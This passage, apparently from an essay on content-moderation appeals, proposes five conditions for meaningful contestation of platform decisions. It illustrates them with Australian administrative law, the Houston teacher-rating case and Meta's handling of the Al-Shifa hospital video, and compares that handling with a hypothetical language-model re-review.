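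Kaminski and Urban argue for an individual right in addition to regulation of the whole system, and that seems right for serious decisions. With limited money, a platform may do more good by fixing the classifier that hides comments than by reviewing hidden comments one by one. But if a company wrongly takes away someone's business account, it owes that person the account back, however well it treats later users.

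### A test of real contestation

These arguments point to five conditions that an appeal must meet before someone can really contest a decision.

| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The person knows the reason | The notice identifies the post and the rule, and says how the post broke it |
| They can add something new | The form accepts an explanation and evidence |
| The reviewer can act on it | The reviewer sees the new material and can choose any outcome the rules allow |
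| The reply addresses it | The answer deals with the user's main point, and a better point could have changed the result |
| A further step exists | The user can take the case to someone who didn't make the decision |

Most of these have a counterpart in Australian administrative law, which Lyons and colleagues propose as a model for challenging algorithmic decisions. In Australia, someone affected by a government decision can ask for a statement of the facts found, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision.

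Their example of what happens without such a statement comes from Houston, where the school district rated teachers with a statistical system and ended some of their contracts because of the ratings. The company that owned the system kept its workings secret. Twelve teachers and their union successfully argued in court that they had no meaningful way to challenge the ratings. Platform users often know even less. Suzor, West and colleagues (2019), in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?*, analysed 380 survey responses from moderated users to identify gaps in what they knew about the decisions against them.

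The second condition follows from the calibration arithmetic, because only new information can distinguish an innocent user from the others. Australian best practice goes further and gives people a chance to respond before an unfavourable decision. Platforms could do the same before closing an established account.

The third condition concerns the reviewer's powers. In Australia, a tribunal that reviews the merits of a decision can make a new one, while a court that reviews only its lawfulness has to send the case back. The support agent PRAZZLE's founder reached apparently could not make a new decision or send the case back.

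The fourth condition is the easiest to fake, so platforms need to rerun past appeals with the user's argument removed or improved, as suggested earlier.

The last condition is needed because any reviewer can be wrong, and because the company is judging its own decision.

The five conditions depend on one another, so meeting only four may achieve nothing. For example, a detailed notice and a large text box don't help if the reviewer never sees what the user wrote.

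The test also requires more than disclosure. Ranking Digital Rights' *G6(b). Process for content moderation appeals*, a checklist for rating companies, covers whether they clearly disclose things like their process and timeframe for reviewing appeals. A company could do well on those two items by disclosing that software rejects every appeal within a minute.

### The test applied to the Al-Shifa video

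Meta's rejection of the appeal over the hospital video was a clear case of score reuse. The table compares it with a hypothetical re-review of the same video by a language model.

| Condition | Score reuse, as it happened | Language-model re-review |
|---|---|---|
| The person knows the reason | Unclear | Yes, if the notice is specific |
| They can add something new | Nothing that could count | Yes, with a text box and attachments |
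| The reviewer can act on it | No | Only with the right instructions and options |
| The reply addresses it | No | Yes, if the argument affected the decision |
| A further step exists | Yes, but the Oversight Board takes few cases | Yes, if the platform or the law provides one |

Nothing the user wrote could have changed the outcome, and Meta's tools apparently couldn't apply a warning screen. The appeal therefore failed the middle three conditions, and a clearer notice would not have changed that.

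Suppose a language model handles the appeal and receives the video, the caption, the user's message and the whole policy. If it adds a warning screen and explains that the caption shows an intent to inform, the appeal meets the third and fourth conditions without human involvement.

An instruction to apply the specific rule literally, like the one Meta gave its human reviewers, would undo this. The model could still write two polite paragraphs about the user's intentions, even though the user's argument could not have changed the decision. Only the company could tell, unless it let outsiders test the system. A human reviewer under the same instruction would also fail the third condition.

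An appeal can also meet all five conditions and still end in the wrong decision. If the second model's errors resemble the first's as closely as they did in some of the experiments, even a genuine re-review could leave more than half of the original mistakes uncorrected. The further step is then especially important and has to lead to a reviewer who is likely to make different mistakes. For an established account, that should be a person with the time to read the file and the power to reopen the account.
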